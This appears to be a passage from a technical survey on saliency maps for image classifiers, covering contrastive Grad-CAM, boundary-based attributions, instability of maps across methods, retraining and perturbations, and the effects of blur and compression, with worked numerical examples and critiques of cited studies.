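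The second experiment deals more directly with borderline images. It used photographs from CUB-200, a collection covering 200 bird species, but only those in which the second most probable species, the runner-up, had a probability above 0.1. For each photograph, Wang and Wang drew an ordinary and a contrastive Grad-CAM map of the runner-up, again with negative values. They then blurred everything except the map's positive regions or everything except its negative regions. The table shows the runner-up's average share of the combined probability of the two leading species.

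| Regions left sharp | Original: ordinary map | Original: contrastive map | Replication: ordinary map | Replication: contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Positive for the runner-up | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative for the runner-up | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Keeping only the contrastive map's positive regions sharp made the runner-up the favourite on average, while keeping only its negative regions sharp reduced the runner-up's share. With the ordinary map, the share moved towards one half whichever regions stayed sharp. In the original experiment, the ordinary map's negative regions helped the runner-up slightly more than its positive regions did. The sign in an ordinary map was therefore a poor guide to which of the two species a region favoured.

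Wang and Wang found the same advantage for contrastive maps on photographs of aircraft, food, flowers and cars. Eriksson and colleagues repeated only the bird experiment, but they blurred equal numbers of pixels for both kinds of map, so the contrastive map's advantage can't come from keeping more of the picture. They also object that the test favours the contrastive map by design, because it measures changes in probability, which only the contrastive map explains. The results support using a contrastive map to explain the choice between two classes, but they don't show that it is a better map of a class score or that it helps people.

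The appearance of the maps did not replicate. Eriksson and colleagues' maps had much larger negative areas than the original ones, and ordinary Grad-CAM produced more negative than positive area for every bird shown, the opposite of what Wang and Wang had reported. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently, but could not check because the original paper does not describe its procedure. They also found a faulty equation in that paper and a wrongly stated limit on the size of the pixel changes in its first experiment.

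Using a contrastive map made much less difference when the decision was clear. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring on photographs whose runner-up had a probability below 0.1. When they kept only the positive regions for the winner, the winner's average share was 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one. The two kinds of map also looked the same to them when the runner-up's probability was close to zero.

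A contrastive formula cannot make a method work on a network it doesn't suit. Eriksson and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, which exchanges information between distant image patches at every layer, and most of the maps seemed unrelated to the photographs. Another method, which traces the flow of information between patches, worked better. In a photograph of a plate with pad thai and rice, it highlighted the noodles for one class and the rice for the other, and the contrastive version of the map was more detailed.

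### When three classes compete

The choice of rival is simple if two classes hold nearly all the probability. The next table adds a fox to the constructed example of the borderline animal, with contributions chosen to give it the same score as the dog. The probabilities are 38 per cent for cat and 31 per cent each for dog and fox. The last column subtracts half of each rival's contribution, because the rivals have equal weights.

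| Region | Cat | Dog | Fox | Cat against dog | Cat against fox | Cat against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | +1.6 | −0.2 | +0.70 |
| Muzzle | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −1.05 |
| Coat | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 | +1.1 | +0.55 |
| Sum | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.20 |

The ears are the main evidence for a cat when the rival is a dog, but count slightly against a cat when the rival is a fox. The coat is neutral in the first comparison and decisive in the second. All three contrastive maps have the same sum, and each is correct for the pair of classes it compares.

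The max contrast uses whichever rival scores highest, so a tiny change in the fox's score could switch the map from one column to the other. It also gives the two leading classes maps that are exact opposites, with no information about the third. Wang and Wang show a bird classified as a groove-billed ani (0.484), a fish crow (0.251) or a shiny cowbird (0.182). The bird's head supported both ani and cowbird, but the weighted contrast showed that it supported the cowbird more strongly, while the max contrast compared only ani and crow. With 200 species, the one serious rival makes up only 1/199 of the average in the mean contrast, whose maps were almost identical to ordinary Grad-CAM in both the original study and the replication.

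*DiffGradCAM* (2025) adds a version that subtracts the logarithm of the sum of the rivals' exponentiated scores from the target class's score, and recommends it when one rival dominates. This difference equals $\ln\big(p_t/(1-p_t)\big)$, whose gradient is the bracket in the softmax formula, so this version uses the weighted contrast in another form.

A user can also name the rival. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020), Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues do this by calculating how the network would have to change to give the image the rival's label. Their map for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" highlights the bird's neck, while ordinary Grad-CAM highlights its body. They also mapped a photograph that a network had labelled "bull-mastiff" against each of the other 999 ImageNet classes. Most of the maps were much the same and highlighted the dog's face, as one would expect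 for rivals like golf ball and minibus. The map against boxer, a similar breed, highlighted the snout. A contrastive map is therefore most specific when the rival is plausible, as the runner-up for a borderline image usually is.

CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose, uses as rivals the classes that the network has most often confused with the target class. It averages the rivals' gradients and removes from the target's gradient the part that points in the same direction as that average. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, but removing shared directions makes a low overlap likely by design. Because the rivals depend only on the target class, they may not include the runner-up class for a particular image.

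Williamson and colleagues also removed the highlighted pixels and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. CASE did about as well as Grad-CAM on every network, but on VGG two other methods produced significantly larger drops. They suggest this may be because features shared between classes can affect the network's confidence more than distinctive ones do. The revised edition of *CASE* (2025) therefore claims to match other methods on faithfulness only "in most settings".

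### A yes-or-no output is already a contrast

A system that detects a single finding has no second score to subtract. With two classes, softmax gives

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

With two classes, the softmax probability of one class is the sigmoid function applied to the difference between the two scores. The single score of a collapsed-lung detector is therefore already equivalent to the score for "collapsed lung" minus the score for "no collapsed lung". Wang and Wang prove for linear classifiers that training a single output is equivalent to training the difference between two. The gradients of the single score and the probability have the same direction, so a contrastive formula adds nothing.

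Many medical systems have a separate yes-or-no output for each finding, so they can report both pneumonia and a collapsed lung, or neither. Subtracting the pneumonia map from the collapsed-lung map would then explain a choice between them that the system doesn't make.

### Maps that start from the nearest boundary

In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) use as their baseline the image on the decision boundary nearest to the one they want to explain. Finding it exactly is computationally intractable for large networks, so they run three programs that search for small edits that change the label and keep the closest result.

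Wang and colleagues are interested in the normal to the decision boundary at the point nearest the image. This is the direction at right angles to the boundary and the shortest way across it. In a linear classifier with a single output, the gradient has this direction everywhere. A network with ReLU units is made of many linear pieces, and the gradient at an image may belong to a piece that does not contain the nearest part of the boundary. Wang and colleagues prove that if the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, it differs from the normal by at most $\lambda$ times the distance to the boundary. The ordinary gradient should therefore be close to the normal for images very near the boundary in pixel terms, unless $\lambda$ is large.

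The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is the gradient of the winning class's score at the nearest boundary point. The normal of a boundary between two classes is instead the gradient of the difference between their scores, and the two gradients can point in different directions when there are several classes. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) is Integrated Gradients with the nearest boundary point as its baseline. It accounts for all the linear pieces between that point and the image, and avoids the arbitrary choice between a black and a white baseline.

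Wang and colleagues tested the methods on 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using hand-drawn boxes around the objects. On a standard network, 87 per cent of the attributions inside the box were positive with BIG, against 51 per cent with ordinary Integrated Gradients and 50 per cent with both BSM and the plain gradient. BIG did less well on the share of total attribution that fell inside the box, scoring 0.54 against 0.50 for Integrated Gradients and 0.55 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image. BSM and the plain gradient both scored 0.47.

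Some of BIG's lead on the first measure probably comes from its arithmetic. Take an image with two pixels and a cat-minus-dog margin of 0.2, and let the gradient of the margin be 3 for the first pixel and −4 for the second. If the network is linear between the image and the boundary, the nearest tied image differs from it along that same gradient, by +0.024 and −0.032. Integrated Gradients multiplies each difference by its slope:

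$$0.024 \times 3 = 0.072 \qquad\quad -0.032 \times (-4) = 0.128$$

The attributions add up to 0.2, as completeness requires, and both are positive. They would be non-negative for any gradient, because each is a positive constant times the square of a slope. Real networks are not linear, and BIG explains a class score instead of the margin, so this rule is not exact in practice. It still suggests that BIG is a poor choice for showing the evidence on both sides of a close decision. BIG's map shows how an image differs from the nearest point where two classes tie, and for a borderline image that difference is tiny until software rescales it.

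The boxes are also an imperfect standard, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If a network relied on the background, a faithful map would score badly. Wang and colleagues also did not select their photographs for small margins, so the results do not directly measure how BIG performs on borderline images.

### A clear map of a close decision

Subtracting one class's score from another's hides the evidence the classes share, such as the coat. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) keeps this information by reporting a feature's effect on each score as well as on the difference. The method works with "concepts", which are recurring visual patterns that a program extracts from a late layer of the network. It applies Integrated Gradients to the difference between the two scores.

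The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds, and for this pair several concepts strongly raised both scores, so their effects partly cancelled in the difference between them. It confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and for that pair more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle. One pattern in the beagle set supported the foxhound, which would not have been visible if the concepts had been ranked only by their importance to the beagle score.

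Visser and colleagues tested the rankings on 202 pairs of classes. Removing the two highest-ranked concepts moved the margin in the expected direction more than removing random concepts did. For concepts that favoured the rival, the contrastive ranking also clearly beat a ranking by importance to one class. All the results come from a single network. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact sizes of the values, because the concepts only approximate the network's activity, and they leave it to future work to use the method for deciding when a classifier should abstain.

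A contrastive map can look clear even when the classifier barely favours one class, if the evidence for each class comes from a different part of the image. In the "cat rather than dog" map of the borderline animal, the ears contribute +1.6 and the muzzle −1.4, so they appear in strong, opposite colours although the margin is only +0.2. If the muzzle contributed −1.8, the map would look almost the same, but the margin would be −0.2 and the classifier would output "dog".

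People may well read a clear contrastive map as a sign that the classifier is certain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, report that users were significantly more confident with contrastive maps than with standard ones. For a borderline image, that extra confidence could be misplaced unless the display also shows the margin.

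## Why do different methods, retrained models and near-identical inputs give different maps?

Even after choosing to explain "cat rather than dog", a user can get different maps of the same photograph. Another method may measure a different quantity, and a retrained network of equal accuracy may use different evidence. An invisible change to the pixels may alter the gradients that some methods use. It may also change the predicted class, and software that explains the predicted class then produces a map for a different class. Of these four causes, only the last necessarily involves a small margin.

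### One network, several methods

Suppose a cat score is the product of two numbers, one for how clearly the ears show and one for how clearly the muzzle shows. In one photograph the numbers are 1 and 3, so the score is 3. The gradient is 3 for the ears and 1 for the muzzle, because a small increase in the ear number raises the score three times as much as the same increase in the muzzle number. Occlusion gives 3 for each region, because hiding either one reduces the score to zero. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, with a baseline of zero, give 1.5 for each. All these values are correct, but the gradient ranks the ears first while the other methods rank the two regions equally.

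Krishna and colleagues documented conflicts between attribution methods in 2022 as the "disagreement problem" (noted in Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, *The Attribution Impossibility*, 2026). Two methods can disagree without either being faulty, so counting how many methods highlight a region gives weak evidence that the region matters.

LIME and KernelSHAP use random masks, so running either method twice on the same photograph and network can also give different maps. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on 50 cases from each of four tabular datasets. They measured how much the features' ranges of attribution scores across runs overlapped, then counted how many of the top-ranked features stayed clearly apart from one another. For random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, SHAP's count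 was at least as high as LIME's in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

In a test on artificial data, this count fell as the number of features within the same range of importance grew. A ranking of hundreds of superpixels in a map should therefore be less reliable than a ranking of ten columns in a table, although Conti and colleagues' main experiments do not include images.

More samples reduce this kind of noise. Caraker and colleagues reran KernelSHAP on one fixed neural network with 30 input features and called a pair of features unstable if their order flipped more than 10 per cent of the time. With 50 reference cases as the baseline, 11 per cent of pairs were unstable, compared with 4 per cent with 200. When they compared 20 separately trained networks instead, 87 per cent were unstable.

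### Equal accuracy from different evidence

Training usually starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so two runs can produce equally accurate networks that use different cues. Suppose pointed ears and whiskers always appear together in the training photographs. One network could add 2 to the cat score for pointed ears, another 2 for whiskers, and a third 1 for each. Each training photograph would get the same score from all three, but their maps would differ even for an image that is clearly a cat. For an animal with pointed ears and no visible whiskers, the three networks would add 2, 0 and 1, so retraining could change the label as well as the map.

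Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can simultaneously match every good model, stay the same after retraining, and decide the order of every pair. If two good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, a fixed ranking that decides every pair must contradict one of the models. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of many models and reporting a tie where the models disagree.

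The problem occurs only when features are both strongly correlated and similarly important. In a table of breast cancer measurements, two features with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48 per cent between training runs, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its flip rate was 2 per cent.

The theorem applies only partly to image classifiers. It concerns each feature's importance over a whole dataset, but a given pixel may show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next. The proof also works for two regions of a single image, but only if different good networks rank those regions in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues argue that opposite rankings are inevitable when swapping two features changes neither the data nor the type of model. Swapping a cat's ears with its muzzle does not meet that condition,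 but mirroring can, because a mirrored convolutional network is still a convolutional network. If the training data look the same when mirrored, any network that favours the left ear in a perfectly symmetrical photograph of a cat has an equally accurate mirrored version that favours the right.

*The Attribution Impossibility* is a preprint, and its experiments use mostly tabular data and some text. Its theorem doesn't involve the margin, so it applies equally to clear and close decisions.

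Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of retraining on image classifiers in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. For each setting, they trained 100 copies of ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 or on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Each setting varied the initial weights, the order of the images or the random switching-off of units during training (dropout), except one that varied all three. They took pairs of similarly accurate networks that gave an image the same label, and measured how many of the highest-valued pixels the two networks' maps shared.

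On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced this overlap more than changing the order or the dropout did. On images, the differences between the sources of randomness were smaller. The maps could still disagree, since several sources can reduce the overlap by similar amounts. Apicella and colleagues report that similarly accurate networks can have noticeably different maps, but they cannot tell whether the data or the type of network made the differences between sources smaller on images.

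Networks of similar accuracy also gave different labels to up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images. An image counted even if only one of as many as 100 networks gave it a different label from the rest, so this figure overstates how often two particular networks disagree.

### A steady score with an unsteady slope

A score can stay almost constant while its slope changes completely. Take a score with a tiny ripple:

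$$f(x) = x + 0.01\,\sin(1000x)$$

The ripple never moves the score by more than 0.01, but the slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which varies between 11 and −9. Changing $x$ by about 0.003 can take the slope from one extreme to the other. A gradient map would then show strong opposition where it had shown strong support, even if the margin stayed at about 5.

Curvature measures how fast the slope changes. For an image, the Hessian, a table of second derivatives, records how each pixel's slope changes when any pixel changes. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues add up these changes along a path from an image $x$ to an altered image $x'$. If the path has length $L$ and the size of the Hessian never exceeds $H^*$, then

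$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le H^* L$$

In the ripple example, the second derivative reaches 10,000, so the bound on the change in slope over a distance of 0.00314 is 31. The actual change is 20. The formula for the bound does not include the margin.

In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered images almost invisibly so that the label stayed the same but the map changed substantially. The same year, in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski and others made the map resemble a picture of their choice while keeping all the class scores nearly constant. This also kept the margin nearly constant, so the attack does not depend on bringing the image close to the decision boundary, and a large margin does not guarantee a stable map.

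Even random changes to an image can alter its map. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) added random noise to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Noise with a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2.5 per cent of the pixel range reduced accuracy only mildly, but it clearly reduced the correlation between the maps from before and after the noise was added. Some predicted labels probably changed too, so curvature may not be the only cause of the drop in correlation.

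Dombrowski and colleagues made the maps more stable by changing how they trained the network. They kept the weights small, penalised the Hessian directly, and replaced ReLU with Softplus, a similar function whose slope changes gradually instead of jumping. The three changes worked best together.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tested adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it. They used only correctly classified images and noise that left the label unchanged. On three image collections, maps from ordinary networks changed the most as the noise increased. Maps changed less with adversarial training, and less still when the feature maps in an early layer were also smoothed. But adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent, and smoothing recovered only 0.3 percentage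 points.

Stable maps may also give people too much confidence. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students how much they trusted each classification based on its map. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 2.02 for ordinary networks and 3.14 for adversarially trained networks with smoothing. The more trusted networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on both of the study's image datasets.

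### When the label flips

Software often explains the class with the highest score. Suppose a shadow reduces the ears' contribution to the cat score from 2.0 to 1.7 for the borderline animal in the cat and dog table. The cat score falls to 3.7, just below the dog score of 3.8, so the software shows the dog map instead of the cat map.

| Region | Cat map before | Cat map after | Displayed map after |
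|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Muzzle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Coat | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with cat map before | 1 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

When the top class switches from cat to dog, the cat map barely changes, but the software now displays the dog map, whose highest value is at the muzzle instead of the ears. A contrastive map of the top class against the runner-up changes even more, because "cat rather than dog" becomes "dog rather than cat" and every sign reverses. If the software removes negative values, the colour in the contrastive map moves from the ears to the muzzle.

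If the software explains whichever class wins, an edit that flips the prediction also changes which class the map explains. Comparing the maps from before and after the edit then measures that change as well as any instability in the evidence. Explaining the same class both times avoids this problem, as does drawing maps for both leading classes. A detector for a single finding has only one score, so its map does not switch if the software always explains that score.

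### What counts as a stable map

Researchers compare maps in several ways, and the results can conflict. Dombrowski and colleagues mainly use the correlation between pixel values, while Apicella and colleagues use the overlap between the highest-valued pixels. Measures that depend on rank can be affected by changes too small to notice. In the cat and dog table, the clear cat's ears and muzzle contribute 1.6 and 1.5, so a change of just over 0.1 would reverse their order but leave the coloured map looking much the same.

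Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares the average, variation and pattern of values in small windows of two maps. Identical maps score 1. Relative output stability divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores. Lower values are better, and a map that changes while the class scores barely change gets a high value.

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training improved the first of these measures and worsened the second. For gradient maps of Fashion-MNIST images, relative output stability rose from 11.03 to 13.12, and smoothing then lowered it to 11.77. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 2.33 to 2.55, and smoothing lowered it by only 0.01.

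Part of this conflict may arise because the measure divides the change in the map by the change in the network's scores. Suppose noise changes one network's map by 10 per cent and its scores by 0.5, for a ratio of 0.2. If noise changes another network's map by 6 per cent and its scores by 0.1, the ratio is 0.6. The second network's map is steadier, but its ratio is worse because its scores are steadier still. Adversarial training aims to keep the output steady, so it can raise this ratio without making the maps change more. The similarity scores may also make maps from adversarially trained networks look more stable than they are, because the training concentrates the colour on fewer pixels and the large blank areas of two such maps match easily.

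### Are maps less stable near the boundary?

Label flips are more likely near the boundary, but the other three sources of disagreement do not depend directly on the margin. In the simplest case, a single-layer detector with a threshold of 0.5, the gradient of the probability changes least near the boundary. It differs between images only by the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability, and rescaling the maps removes this difference. Without rescaling, the gradient shrinks by 1 per cent when the logit moves from 0 to 0.2, compared with 17 per cent when the logit moves from 3 to 3.2, far from the boundary.

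In deep networks, being near the decision boundary may plausibly be linked to having an unstable map, but only for some images. Where training examples are scarce, the training data do little to determine the scores or their slopes, so both may vary from one training run to the next. This applies to unfamiliar images, such as the zebra shown to a network that has learned only ordinary horses. It gives no reason to expect an unstable map for a sharp photograph of a familiar cat beside a familiar dog.

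Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, examined how a model's uncertainty relates to the stability of its explanations. They propose measuring uncertainty first, then using a more thorough explanation method for uncertain cases or postponing the explanation. Most of their evidence comes from tabular data. In three datasets, on wine, beans and rice, they sorted the cases into three equal groups by how much the trees of a random forest disagreed. They then added noise to 50 cases from each group and compared the SHAP rankings before and after. In every dataset, the most uncertain group had the least stable rankings.

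For two classes, this is partly a test of the margin, because strong disagreement between trees implies a fairly small margin when the threshold is 0.5. If the trees' probabilities average $p$, their variance cannot exceed $p(1-p)$, so a variance of 0.2 is possible only if the average is between 0.28 and 0.72. A small margin does not imply strong disagreement, however, because every tree could return exactly 0.5.

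Mikriukov and colleagues also tested how well uncertainty identifies stable explanations. They made 5,000 noisy copies of cases from each dataset and set aside the more uncertain half. Of the rest, 73.5 per cent had stable explanations for wine, 99.6 per cent for beans and 100 per cent for rice. Their precision and recall figures imply that about 64, 81 and 88 per cent were stable before the selection. Some of the gain probably comes from setting aside the noisiest copies, because the copies had ten different noise levels and stronger noise tends to raise uncertainty and reduce stability. With a neural network and LIME, setting aside the more uncertain half of the wine data slightly reduced average stability, from 0.747 to 0.725.

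In another experiment, Mikriukov and colleagues removed the features that SHAP ranked highest. The output changed more for cases with low uncertainty, which they interpret as greater faithfulness. But they measured the change in log-odds (logits), a scale that stretches differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 changes the log-odds by 2.40, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.46 changes them by only 0.36. Confident predictions can therefore show larger changes even if their explanations are no more faithful.

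The image experiment used photographs of tomato leaves that were healthy or had one of two diseases. Mikriukov and colleagues sampled 100 of the 847 test images and applied seven noise levels, including zero. They ran the network 50 times on each image, switching off different units each time, and measured the model's uncertainty as the variance of the probabilities. They measured stability as the structural similarity between each image's maps with and without noise. The correlation between uncertainty and similarity was −1.0 for both Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

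This perfect correlation is between seven pairs of averages, one pair for each noise level. It means only that average uncertainty rose and average similarity fell at every step. Any quantity that rises steadily with noise would have the same correlation with similarity. The correlation therefore does not show that more uncertain leaves had less stable maps at a given noise level. Mikriukov and colleagues do show examples that fit this idea, but they come from the two extremes of uncertainty. At the strongest noise, similarity stayed above 0.47 for leaves with very low uncertainty and was about 0.3 for leaves with high uncertainty.

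Model uncertainty on these images is also a poor substitute for the margin. If all 50 runs gave two diseases equal probabilities, the variance would be zero even though the decision was a tie. If half the runs gave the leading class a probability of 0.6 and half gave it 1.0, the average would be 0.8, far from a tie, but the variance would be 0.04, the level above which Mikriukov and colleagues call their example leaves highly uncertain. Their maps explain the predicted class, so if noise changed a leaf's label, its map may also have switched to another class, which would make its evidence look less stable than it was.

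The other image experiments do not settle the question either. Dombrowski and colleagues average over the whole test set and Bhusal and colleagues over 1,000 images, so their results do not separate borderline images from clear ones. Apicella and colleagues leave out pairs of networks that disagree about an image's label, which removes many of the comparisons for borderline images. A direct test would group images by margin, add the same noise to every group and explain the same class throughout. It would also report separately on images whose label changed.

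## What do blur, noise and compression do to the prediction and its map?

Blur, noise and compression can move an image close to the decision boundary by destroying the detail that separates two classes. They can also move it well past the boundary, so that the classifier assigns a high probability to a wrong label. The outcome depends on how much detail is lost and on whether the network treats the damaged image as evidence for another class.

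### How each kind of damage changes the picture

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. In Gaussian blur, the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels. If a pattern of light and dark stripes repeats every $P$ pixels, the blur multiplies its contrast by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$$

A blur with $\sigma = 16$ preserves 95 per cent of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 320 pixels, 29 per cent in those that repeat every 64, and less than 1 per cent in those that repeat every 32. An animal's outline can therefore remain visible after a blur removes the texture of its fur. Shrinking a photograph has a similar effect because a coarser grid cannot hold fine patterns. If the software drops pixels without averaging them first, fine stripes can reappear as broad stripes that were not in the scene.

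Networks that rely on texture should suffer most from this loss. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Geirhos and colleagues that attributes vision models' blur sensitivity to this reliance. The explanation may not be general, since *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites a large-scale evaluation in which several assumptions about how such biases affect robustness did not hold.

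Noise adds random differences between neighbouring pixels, creating fine detail that is not in the scene. Vision models are particularly vulnerable to such fine-grained changes, according to the studies reviewed in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026).

JPEG compression removes some detail from an image and adds some that wasn't there. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for the fine ones. Weak fine patterns are lost because their strength rounds to zero. The rounding also leaves visible edges between blocks and ripples beside sharp outlines, which a network may respond to as if they were part of the object.

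A colour or lighting error preserves most of the detail in an image but changes the pixel values the network receives. For example, a camera with the wrong white balance multiplies the red, green and blue values by different factors. A network trained on normally coloured photographs may not have learned to handle the result. This kind of error therefore causes model uncertainty, whereas blur causes data uncertainty by removing detail.

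### When the margin shrinks and when the error is confident

In a constructed example, two networks classify images as either a golf ball or a ping-pong ball. In both, a round white shape adds 2 to each class's score, and sharp dimples add another 3 to the golf ball score. Network A uses no other features, while network B also adds up to 2 to the ping-pong score for a smooth surface. The table shows what happens as blur removes a golf ball's dimples.

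| Contrast left in the dimples | Network A: margin for golf ball | Network A: probability | Network B: margin for golf ball | Network B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +3.0 | 0.95 | +3.0 | 0.95 |
| 40% | +1.2 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 | −2.0 | 0.12 |

As blur increases, network A loses its evidence and ends at a tie, while network B passes through a tie and ends with a probability of 88 per cent for ping-pong ball, because in network B missing dimples count as evidence for that class. Class scores change continuously with blur, so every change of label passes through a tie, but a photograph is borderline only if its blur is close to the level at which the tie occurs.

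Something similar may happen to many images at once. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* describes a finding by Bao and colleagues about CLIP encoders, networks that turn images into lists of numbers for comparison with text. As corruption became more severe, these lists became more alike, both within classes and between them. Suppose each image's list moves towards a common point until only a fraction $k$ of the original distance is left. If the last step of the classifier is linear, an image's margin $m$ becomes

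$$m' = m_0 + k\,(m - m_0)$$

where $m_0$ is the margin at the common point. All margins shrink towards zero if that point is neutral. If it favours one class, severe damage eventually pushes images of the other class into a confident error. Network B follows this formula with $m_0 = -2$.

Weak noise mostly moves the margin up or down at random. If these shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a margin of 0.2 changes sign in about 34 per cent of noisy copies, while a margin of 3 almost never does. Strong noise can also push the margin in a consistent direction. ReLU removes a unit's negative responses to noise, so they cannot cancel the positive ones. A unit that responds to gravel may then become active all over a noisy image of a smooth wall, and the network may assign high confidence to a class associated with gravel.

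*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined models that combine images and text, and found that more severe corruption moved some originally wrong answers towards the right one. The harm to originally correct answers was larger than this improvement, also grew with severity, and was greatest under blur. The paper attributes the apparent improvement to unstable predictions, since nothing suggests that the models recognised the damaged images better.

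### The label and the map can change separately

In *Debiased-CAM for bias-agnostic faithful visual explanations of deep convolutional networks*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020) blurred a photograph of a man with a fish. A network they had fine-tuned on blurred photographs still classified it as "fish", but its Grad-CAM map moved from the fish to the man.

A network trained only on sharp photographs classified the image as "dog" at the two strongest blur levels. Its map for "dog" did not highlight the fish. Its map for "fish" also differed from the original map, so the map changed even when the explained class was held fixed.

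The label can also change while the map stays the same. Suppose a light blur reduces every contribution to the borderline animal's cat score by 10 per cent and every contribution to its dog score by 2 per cent. The cat score falls from 4.0 to 3.6 and the dog score from 3.8 to 3.72, so the label changes to "dog". After rescaling, the cat map is identical to the original.

Some tests, such as the one in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026), compare the maps of an original and an altered image only if the classifier gives both the same label. Under some conditions, fewer than one pair in a thousand qualified, and the paper advises caution with the resulting scores.

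Correlation, a common measure of similarity between maps, also does not detect a uniform reduction in contributions. If the baseline has a margin of zero and damage to the image shrinks every contribution to the margin by 90 per cent, a margin of 2 falls to 0.2. The image was clearly classified and is now borderline, but the correlation between the two maps is still 1.

### Training a network to keep its map

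Zhang and colleagues developed Debiased-CAM to make the map of a damaged photograph resemble the map of the clean one. They call the damage "bias". They measure "faithfulness" as the correlation between a network's map of the damaged photograph and the ordinary network's map of the clean one. "Clean-map correlation" is a better name, because the measure does not test what the network's output depends on.

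Zhang and colleagues ran three experiments with blur. The first used ImageNette, which has 13,395 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and the second used NTCIR-12, which has 44,902 photographs of 21 daily activities taken by wearable cameras. In the third, the network wrote captions for photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They scaled the photographs to at most 1,000 pixels a side and, for the two classification tasks, tested them at blur levels of $\sigma = 0$, 8, 16, 24 and 32. A fourth experiment changed the colour temperature of the NTCIR-12 photographs.

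Ordinary fine-tuning penalises a network only for wrong labels, while Debiased-CAM also trains it to reproduce the Grad-CAM maps of clean photographs. The ordinary network first produces these maps. A new network then trains on damaged copies of the photographs, with one penalty for wrong labels and another for the squared difference between its own map and the clean one. The clean maps serve as the targets, so nobody has to mark the right regions by hand. The Grad-CAM calculation becomes part of the new network, as layers without adjustable weights, so the second penalty can change the weights that produce the feature maps. One version also learns to estimate the level of damage, so it can handle images whose level of blur is unknown.

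Clean-map correlation fell as blur increased for every network. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each blur level, and the next table shows the percentage by which each one's correlation exceeded the ordinary network's. If these percentages compare averages, they also limit how high the ordinary network's average correlation could have been, because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

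| Blur ($\sigma$) | ImageNette: fine-tuned | ImageNette: Debiased-CAM | ImageNette: ceiling for ordinary network | NTCIR-12: fine-tuned | NTCIR-12: Debiased-CAM | NTCIR-12: ceiling for ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1% | +6% | 0.94 | −6% | +26% | 0.79 |
| 16 | +6% | +21% | 0.83 | +1% | +73% | 0.58 |
| 24 | +7% | +42% | 0.70 | +15% | +153% | 0.40 |
| 32 | +21% | +71% | 0.58 | +15% | +229% | 0.30 |

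Fine-tuning improved the labels far more than the maps. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a single network on many blur levels, its performance on NTCIR-12 at the strongest blur was 140 per cent higher than the ordinary network's, but its maps' correlation with the clean-image maps was only 44 per cent higher. The matching version of Debiased-CAM improved performance by 302 per cent and correlation by 181 per cent. A likely reason is that a penalty on labels trains the network to use any evidence that gives the right answer. For example, once blur has erased the fish's scales and fins, the man in the image may be better evidence for the label "fish" than the fish is.

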